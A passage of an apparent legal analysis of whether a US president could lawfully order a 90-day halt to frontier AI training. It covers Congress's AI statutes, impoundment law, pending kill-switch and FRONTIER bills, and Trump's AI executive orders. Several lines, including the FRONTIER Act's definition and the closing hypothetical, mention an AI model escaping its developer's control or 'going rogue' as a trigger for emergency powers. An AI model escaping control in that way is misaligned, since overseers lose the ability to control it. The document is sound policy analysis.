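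Lamar had given the main reply to both critics in 1915. He wrote that officials, lawmakers and citizens adjust to a settled practice because they presume that nobody would have allowed unlawful acts to happen so often. On this view, silence is evidence about a power that may already exist, and courts do not have to treat it as a new law. This answers Bellia well, who already allows that silence can show what Congress believes. It also answers part of Morrison's argument, especially for the Iran case, because the 1949 claims act passed both houses and the president signed it. But the reply depends on a long practice, so it does little to support a new kind of order that Congress has had only a few weeks to consider.

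Swaine (2010), in *The Political Economy of Youngstown*, raises a different problem, that presidents know about the framework and plan around it. Because a refusal by Congress is likely to hurt a president in court, he may avoid Congress altogether or seek only its indirect approval. Swaine finds signs of this in case studies and in surveys of executive orders. A president considering order A would face the same incentive. Asking Congress for the power to halt training would risk a refusal, which might move his order from category two to category three. Not asking would avoid that risk but make it harder to convince a judge that the emergency had left no time to go to Congress.

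## What Congress's AI laws and spending show

Even if a president never asks Congress for the power to halt AI training, a challenger would argue that Congress has implicitly refused it by repeatedly voting to promote AI since 2020. If a court agreed, order A would move from category two to category three. Order D, which stops training on federal computers and under federal grants and contracts, faces a more practical problem because Congress has ordered officials to provide some of the things it would stop.

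### What Congress enacted

An appropriation lets an agency spend money. An authorisation of appropriations only states how much Congress may provide later, and Congress often provides less.

| Law | Aim | Money | Risk or safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | American leadership in AI research and in trustworthy AI | About $6.3 billion authorised for 2021–2025 | Safety research, a voluntary risk framework, and risk policies for Energy Department projects |
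| CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | More American chip-making and faster progress in key technologies | $50 billion appropriated for chips; $1 billion authorised for technology research awards | Consider safety and security when choosing who gets those awards |
| 2025 budget law, section 50404 | AI models for science and engineering | $150 million appropriated, available until 30 September 2026 | None |
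| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Military adoption and oversight of AI | None set aside for its AI planning committee | Plan for the risks of future systems, and weigh security against delay |

The challenger would rely mainly on the 2020 Act. Congress passed it as part of a defence bill over President Trump's veto, which had nothing to do with AI. As codified in the United States Code, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) requires the president to set up an initiative whose first purpose is to "ensure continued United States leadership in artificial intelligence research and development". He must provide "sustained and consistent support" for AI research through grants and access to computing. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports university research, must fund AI research. The energy secretary must run an AI research programme and make powerful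 computers at the national laboratories available for it.

In the Act, Congress also said that AI's safety and security risks "might be apparent as early as the basic research stage", and that considering them when designing federally funded research might prevent harm. The energy secretary must review the department's policies for managing risk in AI projects and issue new ones as necessary. An advisory committee must advise the president on matters including progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and whether safety is getting enough attention. In a related section, reproduced by FindLaw, Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

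The CHIPS and Science Act mostly concerns hardware and general research. Stanford HAI's *What the CHIPS and Science Act Means for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts the package at $280 billion, including $200 billion for research in AI, quantum computing, robotics and other fields. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 117-167* (2023) requires the NSF to make awards to speed up progress in certain key technologies, and AI comes first on the initial list.

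Section 50404 of the 2025 budget law, reproduced by CustomsMobile, directed the energy secretary to prepare the department's scientific data for AI and to "initiate seed efforts for self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering". The Department of Energy later announced more than $320 million in awards, funded by this law and other appropriations, in *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. Self-improvement is one of the dangers a president might cite to justify a halt, so a challenger would quote the law's phrase "self-improving artificial intelligence models".

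But $150 million buys little frontier training. At $2 per chip-hour, it would rent 75 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, that is about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. This is enough for one run just above order A's threshold, with almost nothing left for staff or data.

The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up military adoption (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Section 1535 requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). Congress did not define AGI, but Lawfare describes it as AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027. Under another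 section, the National Security Agency must write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage.

Section 1513 comes closest to addressing a halt. It requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI and apply them to its contractors. In doing so, officials must weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the harm of "slowing down" AI development and deployment. Congress therefore treated delay as a drawback that security can sometimes justify.

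### Does promotion imply a refusal?

The challenger would argue that Congress chose leadership in AI, built programmes to achieve it and paid for some of them. A 90-day stop is hard to reconcile with "sustained and consistent support", and Congress set the initiative to run for ten years, until January 2031. Congress also ordered work on self-improving models in 2025, showing that its support had not weakened as AI grew more capable.

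Congress's record on AI risk gives the challenger better evidence. In 2020 Congress knew that AI might be dangerous, and it chose research, ethics fellowships and a voluntary framework. In 2025, with AGI in mind, it chose a planning committee. Both times, it could have given someone the power to stop a training run. The 2020 Act even lets the head of the federal weather and oceans agency withhold models or data used by the agency's AI centre if national security requires it. The challenger would argue that if Congress spelled out such a small power, it would hardly have left a power to stop the whole industry unstated.

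The government would reply that Congress can promote an industry without forbidding restraints on it. Congress promotes aviation, for example, and officials still ground unsafe aircraft. But this example also weakens the government's case, because Congress expressly gave officials that power. The government would add that the 2020 Act aims at leadership in "trustworthy" AI, and that a short pause to fix a dangerous system could serve that aim.

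The government's better argument is that these laws contain no remedy for a dangerous training run. In 1952 Congress had already provided several procedures for keeping defence goods flowing and delaying strikes, and Truman passed over them. The AI laws provide no such procedure, such as appointing a board or seeking an injunction, so order A would not bypass anything in them. NIST's framework does not fill this gap, because NIST writes standards and does not police companies, and a voluntary framework is little use against a developer that refuses to follow it.

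Nearly all the commands in these provisions are also addressed to federal officials. If order A took effect tomorrow, the NSF could still make grants, the Energy Department could still prepare its data, and the Pentagon committee could still meet. The order would require a private developer to stop training without requiring any official to disobey Congress. That makes the government's reply considerably stronger for order A than for order D.

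### How courts infer a conflict

Courts find an implied refusal most readily when Congress has regulated the same conduct and set a limit. Before *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Congress had authorised the navy to stop American ships sailing to French ports, and President Adams's administration told captains to stop ships sailing from French ports as well. The Supreme Court held a captain liable for damages for seizing a ship that had left a French port, because Congress had authorised seizures only of ships sailing to one. The AI laws do not say which training runs a president may stop, so order A does not exceed a limit that Congress set.

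Spending is weaker evidence than regulation. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished federal dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish protected by the Endangered Species Act. Congress had spent more than $100 million on the dam and kept funding it after learning about the fish, but the Court refused to treat those appropriations as an exemption from the Act.

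This ruling would help the government most in defending orders B and C. If the DPA or IEEPA covers a particular halt, Congress does not take that power away merely by spending money on AI. The ruling would help less with order A, because the power to stop work on the dam came from a statute.

In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new nuclear plants, which was to last until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Utilities argued that the ban defeated Congress's purpose of promoting nuclear power, but the Court reasoned that Congress had not meant to promote it at all costs.

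That case is probably the best authority for the government's reply, since Congress had been promoting nuclear power for decades. But California had its own general power to make laws, which a president lacks, and it had to defend its ban on economic grounds because Congress had reserved nuclear safety for federal regulators. The case supports the view that Congress can promote a technology without prohibiting a halt to it, but it does not give the president power to order one.

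These laws should therefore leave order A in category two but weaken its position there. None of them resembles the claims act that helped the president in the Iran settlement case, because none compensates developers for a halt or sets out what should happen during one. A judge who follows Rehnquist's idea of a spectrum would probably place order A closer to prohibition than the Iran settlement, since Congress has generally tried to speed AI up.

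### Federal computers, contracts and grants

Order D starts from a much stronger position than order A because the president would be managing the government's own resources. He supervises the officials who run federal computers, so for those computers the order is largely an instruction to his own staff. But the Constitution gives Congress the final say over federal property, so the president must follow any statute on how officials use it.

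Congress requires the energy secretary to make the national laboratories' powerful computers available for AI research, but also to issue whatever risk policies the department's AI projects need. If the secretary adopted a rule against runs above 10^26 operations as such a policy, the government could claim that Congress had authorised it. The secretary could not plausibly use the same power to close the computers to all AI work, because that would defeat the requirement to make them available.

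As drafted, sample order D stops "training" on federal computers and under federal funding without setting a threshold. Read literally, it would stop a graduate student from training a small model to recognise tumours, and it would disrupt the research Congress told the NSF and the Energy Department to support. Adding the threshold from order A would remove most of the conflict, since very few federally funded projects could afford a run that large.

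Contracts are the easiest part of order D. Many federal contracts for goods, services or research contain a standard stop-work clause that lets the government halt all or part of the work for up to 90 days. The contractor can claim a price adjustment for the extra costs. Order D also lasts 90 days, so agencies could carry out this part by sending letters under existing contracts, and the president would need no new power. For Pentagon contracts, the drafter should include a written comparison of the security benefits and the drawbacks of delay. Section 1513 does not require this comparison for a halt, but a judge would probably want to know that officials had done the weighing Congress asked for with security rules.

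Grants are harder to suspend, because an agency can normally do so only on grounds found in a statute, a regulation or the grant's own terms. In 2018 a federal appeals court used Jackson's third category to reject Trump's order threatening to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. Congress had not authorised that condition, and the court reasoned that a president has no spending power of his own.

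Trump tried something similar with AI in December 2025. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that the president told agencies to find out whether they could withhold discretionary grants from states whose AI laws conflicted with his policy. Order D is easier to defend legally than either of these orders because its condition concerns the work the grant pays for. An agency has an obvious interest in the safety of a training run it funds, but it has a much weaker claim to control what a university trains with its own money, so the order should not cover that training.

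Statutes already provide some of the authority for new grants. The NSF must consider safety and security when it chooses recipients for the technology awards under the CHIPS and Science Act, so it could turn down a proposal for a dangerous training run. The agency has less freedom with an existing grant, because the recipient may have relied on it to hire staff and reserve computing time.

### Money that Congress ordered spent

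If a halt leaves appropriated money unspent, the president faces a separate body of law on impoundment, which means refusing to spend money that Congress has provided, or delaying spending it.

The leading Supreme Court case is *Train v. City of New York* (1975). Congress had passed a water pollution law over President Nixon's veto, authorising up to $5 billion for sewage works in one year and up to $6 billion in the next. Nixon told the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, William Ruckelshaus, to allot no more than $2 billion and $3 billion for those years. New York City sued for its share of the withheld $6 billion.

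The government argued that Congress had left room to allot less by adding "not to exceed" before the sums and dropping "all" from the instruction to allot them. The Court disagreed and held that Russell Train, Ruckelshaus's successor, had to allot the full amounts. It was interpreting one statute and did not decide whether a president ever has a constitutional power to impound. The Court's method matters more for order D than the outcome, because under that method, whether officials may withhold money depends on whether Congress told them to spend a particular sum or merely allowed them to.

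Congress had by then passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, largely in response to Nixon. It covers two situations:

- If the president wants to cancel funding, he can propose a rescission and hold the money for 45 days of congressional session. If Congress does not approve the cancellation in that time, he must release the money.
- If he wants to delay spending, he must report the delay to Congress. He may delay only to provide for contingencies, to save money through changed needs or greater efficiency, or where a law specifically allows it. He cannot delay beyond the end of the fiscal year.

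The original Act also let presidents delay spending because they disagreed with a policy, unless either house of Congress objected. After the Supreme Court struck down such one-house vetoes in the *Chadha* case, an appeals court ruled in 1987 that the president's power to delay spending over policy was invalid too. Congress then wrote the narrower grounds for delay into law.

A president might justify delaying research funds by calling a dangerous AI system a contingency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, would probably ask whether he was keeping the money in reserve for an unexpected need or withholding it because he objected to the research. In the second case, the delay would violate the Act even if it lasted only a week.

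Order D can mostly avoid this problem by stopping the training but letting the spending continue. An agency could use the same appropriation for smaller models, safety tests or data preparation during the 90 days. GAO has also long accepted that officials can take reasonable time to carry out a programme properly, so postponing one training run while they check its safeguards need not count as impoundment.

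The timing also helps, because a halt signed on 5 December 2026 would end on 5 March 2027, leaving agencies almost seven months to spend the fiscal year's money before 30 September. The timing would be much worse for a halt signed in August, because agencies might lose any money they had not committed by the end of September.

Officials could make new commitments with the $150 million from the 2025 budget law only until 30 September 2026, a deadline that has now passed, although they can still pay bills under earlier awards. A halt in December could interrupt those awards, but it wouldn't block new ones because the department can no longer make any with this money. The $6.3 billion for the 2020 Act creates even less of a problem because it consists entirely of authorisations, which ended with the 2025 fiscal year. Any duty to spend now has to come from later appropriations.

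### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Trump's second administration withheld so much appropriated money that courts had to take up these questions again. Their rulings made impoundment harder to challenge but did not make it lawful.

In August 2025, the Supreme Court considered the National Institutes of Health's (NIH) cancellation of about $783 million in medical research grants that no longer matched the administration's priorities. Five justices let NIH stop paying while the case continued, because they thought claims for the money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over government contracts. A different five-justice majority left in place a lower court's ruling against the policy guidance behind the cancellations. In April, the Court had issued a similar 5–4 order about teacher-training grants.

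If later courts follow that approach, researchers could challenge the policy in order D in an ordinary federal court but would have to seek the grant money in the Court of Federal Claims. That court mainly awards damages, so a grantee that won there would be more likely to get money than permission to restart its training run. If the halt lasted 90 days, the money would almost certainly arrive after the halt had ended.

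In late August 2025 Trump proposed cancelling about $4 billion in foreign aid, so near the end of the fiscal year that the money would expire during the 45-day hold. A district judge ordered the administration to spend it, but on 26 September the Supreme Court let Trump keep withholding it. The majority thought the government had shown, at that early stage, that the Impoundment Control Act probably prevented the aid groups from suing under the law normally used to challenge agency decisions. It said this was not a final ruling on the merits, and three justices dissented.

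The Act lets the head of GAO sue to release withheld money, but by the end of 2025 GAO had used that power only once, in 1975. A president could therefore break the Act without facing an effective lawsuit. That would help him keep order D in force, but it would not change the order's Youngstown category, which depends on whether Congress has allowed the action. GAO can still publish its conclusions, as it did in August 2025 when it found that NIH had illegally withheld research money.

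Administrations have done worse in court when Congress wrote a specific prohibition into a spending law. In 2025 NIH tried to cap its payments for universities' overhead at 15%, although Congress had used its annual spending laws since 2018 to stop NIH from changing how it calculated those payments. A federal appeals court in Boston ruled against the cap in January 2026. Congress could protect federal AI training the same way with one sentence in an appropriations act, but none of the AI provisions described here contains one.

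### Placing order D

With a 10^26 threshold and continued spending, most of order D should fall in category one. Congress has authorised agencies to run their computers, manage risk in AI projects and sign contracts they can pause. It has also told the NSF to consider safety when making some of its awards. The president would be telling officials how to use powers they already have. Where no statute governs the use of a federal computer, the order would rest on his general control of the executive branch, and would probably survive even if a court put that part in category two.

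Without a threshold, the order would fall partly in category three. The clearest example is closing the national laboratories' computers to all AI research, because the energy secretary would be refusing to do something Congress ordered. Telling the NSF to stop funding all AI research would have the same problem. The president could not defend either measure by arguing that his control over officials lets him tell them to disregard a statute, unless a court accepted that Congress had no power to give the instruction.

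The drafter should therefore put computers, contracts and grants in separate sections, and tell agencies to keep spending appropriated money on permitted work. Each agency should identify the statute or funding term it is using before it stops a training run. If it cannot find one for a grant, it should let the project continue or negotiate a pause, because a president's wish to halt training does not change the terms of a signed grant.

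## What rejected bills, pending bills and presidential orders show

The enacted AI laws do not mention a halt to training, but several bills do. Since July 2026, members of Congress have proposed letting the homeland security secretary shut down an AI system and the commerce secretary suspend a model's development. A challenger to order A would ask why anyone needs to propose these powers if the president already has them. The challenger would also quote President Trump's orders promising to speed up AI. Courts give bills and orders much less weight than statutes, but either could sometimes damage the president's case.

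### How courts treat bills that failed

The steel case is the challenger's best precedent. In 1947 the House rejected an amendment granting the seizure power that Truman later claimed, and Congress then passed the Taft-Hartley Act without it. Frankfurter could treat that rejection almost as a ban on seizure because it helped to explain a law that Congress did pass.

The Supreme Court has since warned against reading much into a failed proposal. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the federal insurer of private pensions had ordered a bankrupt steelmaker to take back its pension plans. The insurer's opponents relied partly on a 1987 proposal that Congress did not enact. The Court sided with the insurer and said that congressional inaction supports "several equally tenable inferences", including that existing law already contains what the proposal would have added. In a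 2001 case about wetlands, the Court said that members may propose a bill for any number of reasons and reject it for just as many others.

Failed bills carry more weight when Congress has also passed laws on the same subject. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed power over cigarettes under a 1938 statute on drugs and medical devices. The Supreme Court rejected the claim 5–4 in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). The majority relied on six statutes passed since 1965, in which Congress had dealt with smoking by other means, such as warning labels, while the FDA kept telling Congress that it had no power over ordinary cigarettes. Congress had also rejected bills that would have given the agency this power, but the majority said it was not relying on those rejections.

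A lawyer challenging order A could try this argument, with the 2020 AI Act and its successors in place of the tobacco statutes. But the comparison is weak. The tobacco statutes set rules for cigarette companies, while Congress's AI laws mostly instruct federal officials. Also, no official had spent decades telling Congress that presidents cannot halt AI training.

Failed bills can also hurt orders B and C under the major questions doctrine. When the Court applied the doctrine to power-plant emissions in 2022, it noted that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected similar programmes. In the 2023 student debt case, it mentioned that a single Congress had considered more than 80 bills on student loans. Most of those bills never passed, so they were weak evidence of what Congress wanted, but they showed that the subject was important and contested. A challenger could similarly use the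 current AI bills to argue that a halt under the DPA or IEEPA needs clear authorisation.

### A recorded vote and a bill that never moved

Members introduce more than 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress, and a few hundred become law. Many of the rest die because a committee chair never schedules them or the session runs out. Such a bill is evidence of what its sponsors wanted, but it is almost no evidence of what other members wanted, since they may never have read it.

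A recorded vote is better evidence because the members had to take a position on a particular text. The evidence is strongest when they voted on the disputed power, gave their reasons in debate, and then passed a law on the same subject that did not grant that power.

A vote like the one in 1947 could still happen this month. A senator might offer an amendment to the year-end defence package that would let the president stop training runs above 10^26 operations for 90 days. If the Senate rejects it by 70 to 30 because members think the power too dangerous, and Congress then passes the package with a weaker measure on frontier AI, a court could well put order A in category three. Order A's category would not change if the senator withdrew the amendment for lack of time.

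Failed legislation can also help a president. In the Iran settlement case, Rehnquist noted that Congress had considered bills in 1972 to supervise executive agreements, but only required presidents to send it the texts. He counted this as further evidence that Congress accepted the practice.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip that year's budget bill of a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws. Despite its name, the moratorium would not have stopped anyone from training AI. The House had passed a ten-year version in May but then accepted the Senate's text, and the bill became law without the moratorium.

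The vote is strong evidence in form, because it was recorded, lopsided and attached to a law that passed, but it concerned a different subject. Senators who voted to keep state laws on deepfakes or child safety were not considering training runs of 10^26 operations. The government could say that Congress refused to free AI companies from regulation, and the challenger could say that Congress wanted the states to regulate them. Both readings are possible, but neither helps a judge decide whether a president may stop a training run.

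The vote is much more relevant to Trump's attempt to restrain state AI laws by executive order. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican leaders tried to revive the idea in Congress that November. The defence act that became law on 18 December did not include it. A week earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14365, which provided for withholding grants from states and directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every such federal move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A challenger to Trump's order could use the 99–1 vote roughly as Frankfurter used the vote of 1947, because the president was seeking by order something close to what Congress had refused.

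### The bills that would create a power to halt

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order that a system able to cause catastrophic harm be slowed or shut down. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The sponsors described their target as a deployed model that "goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails", so the bill may not reach a model still in training.

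Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. This bill does cover training. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

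The procedure has two stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. It lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
2. The secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.

Commerce could therefore stop a run for up to 135 days without a renewal. It would have to name each developer and model and describe the danger, whereas order A stops a whole class of companies at once.

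The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as order A, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more operations than that. By day 20, the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example has performed only about 7 × 10^25 operations, so its owner could argue that no frontier model exists yet for the secretary to suspend. The government would reply that the bill covers "development", and that its definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only started training such a model. The government's reading is probably better, because a power to suspend development would be of little use if it began after the main training run was over.

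Two more proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, arrived around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, which Obernolte has not formally joined. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on training, because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

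| Proposal | Who could order a halt | What the official could stop | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A system that can cause catastrophic harm | Introduced in the House in July; not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Under the July text, development, deployment or internal use of a named model | Introduced in July; Trahan has since revised it; not enacted |
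| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce Department regulator | Release of a model without approval | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | Dangerous models, through emergency orders and blocks on release | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Other proposals have made no more progress. In mid-September, Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none had a date for a vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

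Congress has delayed acting on these bills, and a court should not treat that delay as a refusal. MONITOR was two days old on 5 December, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking experts for comments on their text in November. Bills that have not passed will expire in January, when an order signed on 5 December would still have about two months to run. A challenger might then tell the judge that Congress had "declined" to enact four halt powers. The government could answer that Congress had only run out of time, and that members can reintroduce the bills.

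### What would change if one passed

Enacting one of these bills would affect the president's legal position more than any number of failed bills. If Congress gave the commerce secretary an emergency power to stop training, an order that used it properly would fall in category one. An order A that ignored it would be very hard to defend under Justice Clark's rule against bypassing procedures Congress has set.

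The July text of the FRONTIER Act is even more explicit. It would make section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would count as authority for such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. A developer could sue to block any order that bypassed section 8. Orders A, B and C would all fall in category three if the president justified them by that kind of risk.

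The clause would apply only if imminent catastrophic risk was all or a substantial part of the reason for the order. A president could try to avoid it by citing another reason, such as foreign spying or a grave but distant danger. But his lawyers would then have to play down imminence, which is the best reason for acting without Congress.

The clause has no legal force while the bill is pending, and it is ambiguous evidence of current law. A challenger could say that its drafters wanted to keep presidents out of this field. The government could reply that there is no point in ruling out other sources of power unless some might exist. The government's reading is slightly more natural, but careful drafters often rule out powers that they doubt anyone has.

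Legislation could also weaken the government's powers. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) said the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company's draft is not evidence of what Congress wants. But if Congress enacted a halt power with a very demanding standard of proof, a president who could not meet that standard might be in a weaker legal position than he is now, while Congress is silent.

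### Does asking for a power mean lacking it?

The sponsors' own words would help the challenger somewhat. Lieu said he wanted the federal government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). His office also said that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models in June. Roll Call described the shutdown order as a "new power". Representative Sara Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). On a natural reading, these people thought the government had no good power to stop a dangerous model, or at least no clear one.

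But existing authority can be unclear without being absent. People often seek a statute to settle a dispute they expect to win, or to add features that existing law lacks. The Kill Switch Act would add daily fines, incident reports and a duty to build the off switch, none of which existing law might provide even if it let a president order a halt. Franklin Roosevelt seized twelve businesses before Congress gave him a general seizure power in 1943, and nobody took the new statute as proof that all twelve seizures had been unlawful.

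Robert Jackson addressed this point two years before the steel case, in *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950). Immigration officials had asked Congress to exempt their deportation hearings from new procedural rules, and the man they wanted to deport argued that this request was an admission that the rules applied. Jackson ruled for him on other grounds but refused to draw that inference. He wrote that agencies should "feel free to ask legislation" that would settle disputes and avoid lawsuits. If every request counted as an admission, officials would stop asking, and Congress would lose its chance to decide.

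The sponsors of these bills are individual members of Congress, who cannot concede on the president's behalf that he lacks the power to halt training. A request for that power from the president himself would be stronger evidence that he lacks it, especially if his lawyers told Congress that he could not act without new legislation. In the tobacco case, the FDA's long record of saying that it lacked authority badly hurt its position.

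Asking Congress and being refused is riskier still. In 2019 Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a border wall, received $1.375 billion, and then took billions more from military accounts under other statutes. A federal appeals court ruled against part of this in 2020. The Supreme Court had meanwhile let construction continue because it thought the groups suing probably had no right to bring the case, and it never ruled on whether the transfers were lawful. Construction went ahead despite the refusal, but Trump could cite statutes on moving military money, while a president defending order A would have no statute to cite.

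### Whose will an executive order expresses

Trump has signed several orders promoting AI, but they don help place a halt on AI training in one of Jackson's categories. The categories depend on Congress's will, and the orders state only the president's policy. Lawyers on both sides will be tempted to quote the orders as "federal policy", but a halt that contradicts them would not for that reason defy Congress.

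He can also withdraw the promise. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and a successor could revoke Trump's. Trump could also sign a new order revoking or amending his own. Until he does, officials may face conflicting instructions, so a halt order should specify which earlier orders it overrides and to what extent. The president could end a halt just as easily, even revoking a 90-day order on its second day.

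Four orders matter most:

- Executive Order 14179, of January 2025, made it federal policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. It told officials to look for actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way.
- Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, concerned state AI laws. It also asked officials to draft legislation that would override many of them, so even here Trump thought a statute would be useful.
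- Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release.
- An order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The September order could cause some confusion, because Trump called on Congress to write the new term into law but existing statutes still use "artificial intelligence". A halt order that banned "Super Intelligence training" would invite an argument about whether it covered ordinary frontier models or only something more advanced. Drafters can avoid this by defining the banned activity by the number of computing operations.

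### The voluntary review framework

Executive Order 14409 is the order a challenger would quote most. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains that a developer may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it more widely. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing their hacking abilities with classified benchmarks. The order also says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

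Although that clause mentions development, its wording only limits what officials may read into this particular order. It doesn't promise that the president won't interfere with training, or deny that other laws give the government power. A temporary ban is also arguably not a licensing or permitting requirement. Commerce issued its export directive against the two Anthropic models ten days later, so the administration did not treat the clause as a general restraint.

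The order's history helps the challenger more. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump disliked parts of the draft and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, and concludes that the administration's AI policy would go no further than voluntary cooperation. If a president thought even a voluntary review might slow American companies too much, a judge may wonder what persuaded him that a compulsory halt was necessary.

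Practice since June has been harder to describe. The administration had not published its framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. The government might cite this practice as evidence that presidents already control frontier models and that Congress has accepted this control.

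That argument would probably fail. Congress can hardly accept a system whose rules it has not seen. Five Democratic senators complained in August about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Five senators do not speak for Congress, but a few months of disputed practice falls far short of the record Taft or Reagan had. A voluntary review before release is also a poor precedent for a compulsory stop to training.

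### The accord and the question of necessity

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia on the same day as the renaming order. He called it "morally binding". According to Basu, the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It also mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Like the executive orders, the accord could not change which Youngstown category a halt order falls into.

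The administration's agreement with six tech companies could hurt the order by giving challengers evidence that a halt was unnecessary. On 3 December the administration's task force met the companies and agreed deadlines (The News International, *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026). Each company is to hire external auditors by 31 December, and its independent board committee is to meet by 31 January. Both dates fall within a 90-day halt signed on 5 December. A developer would ask why the president stopped its work two days after his administration agreed to a timetable for making that work safer.

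The task force and the companies also said that recent AI advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography. If the president justified a halt by saying that AI could break the cryptography protecting banks and the military, challengers would cite that statement at the start of their lawsuit.

Necessity affects the sample orders differently. Congress requires findings about scarcity and defence needs for order B, and an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat for order C. Statements playing down the danger could weaken the case that these conditions are met. Order A has no statutory conditions, but the case for it depends heavily on an emergency too urgent for Congress to handle, and the president's recent optimism would make that emergency harder to believe.

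Judges usually defer to a president on security threats, and he may have learned something new. If a model escaped its developer's control on 4 December, the deadlines agreed the day before would prove little. The order should therefore describe the new facts, with a classified annex if necessary, and explain why audits and voluntary reviews cannot deal with them in time. Repeating that AI is dangerous would not be enough, because the administration knew that when it chose the voluntary approach.

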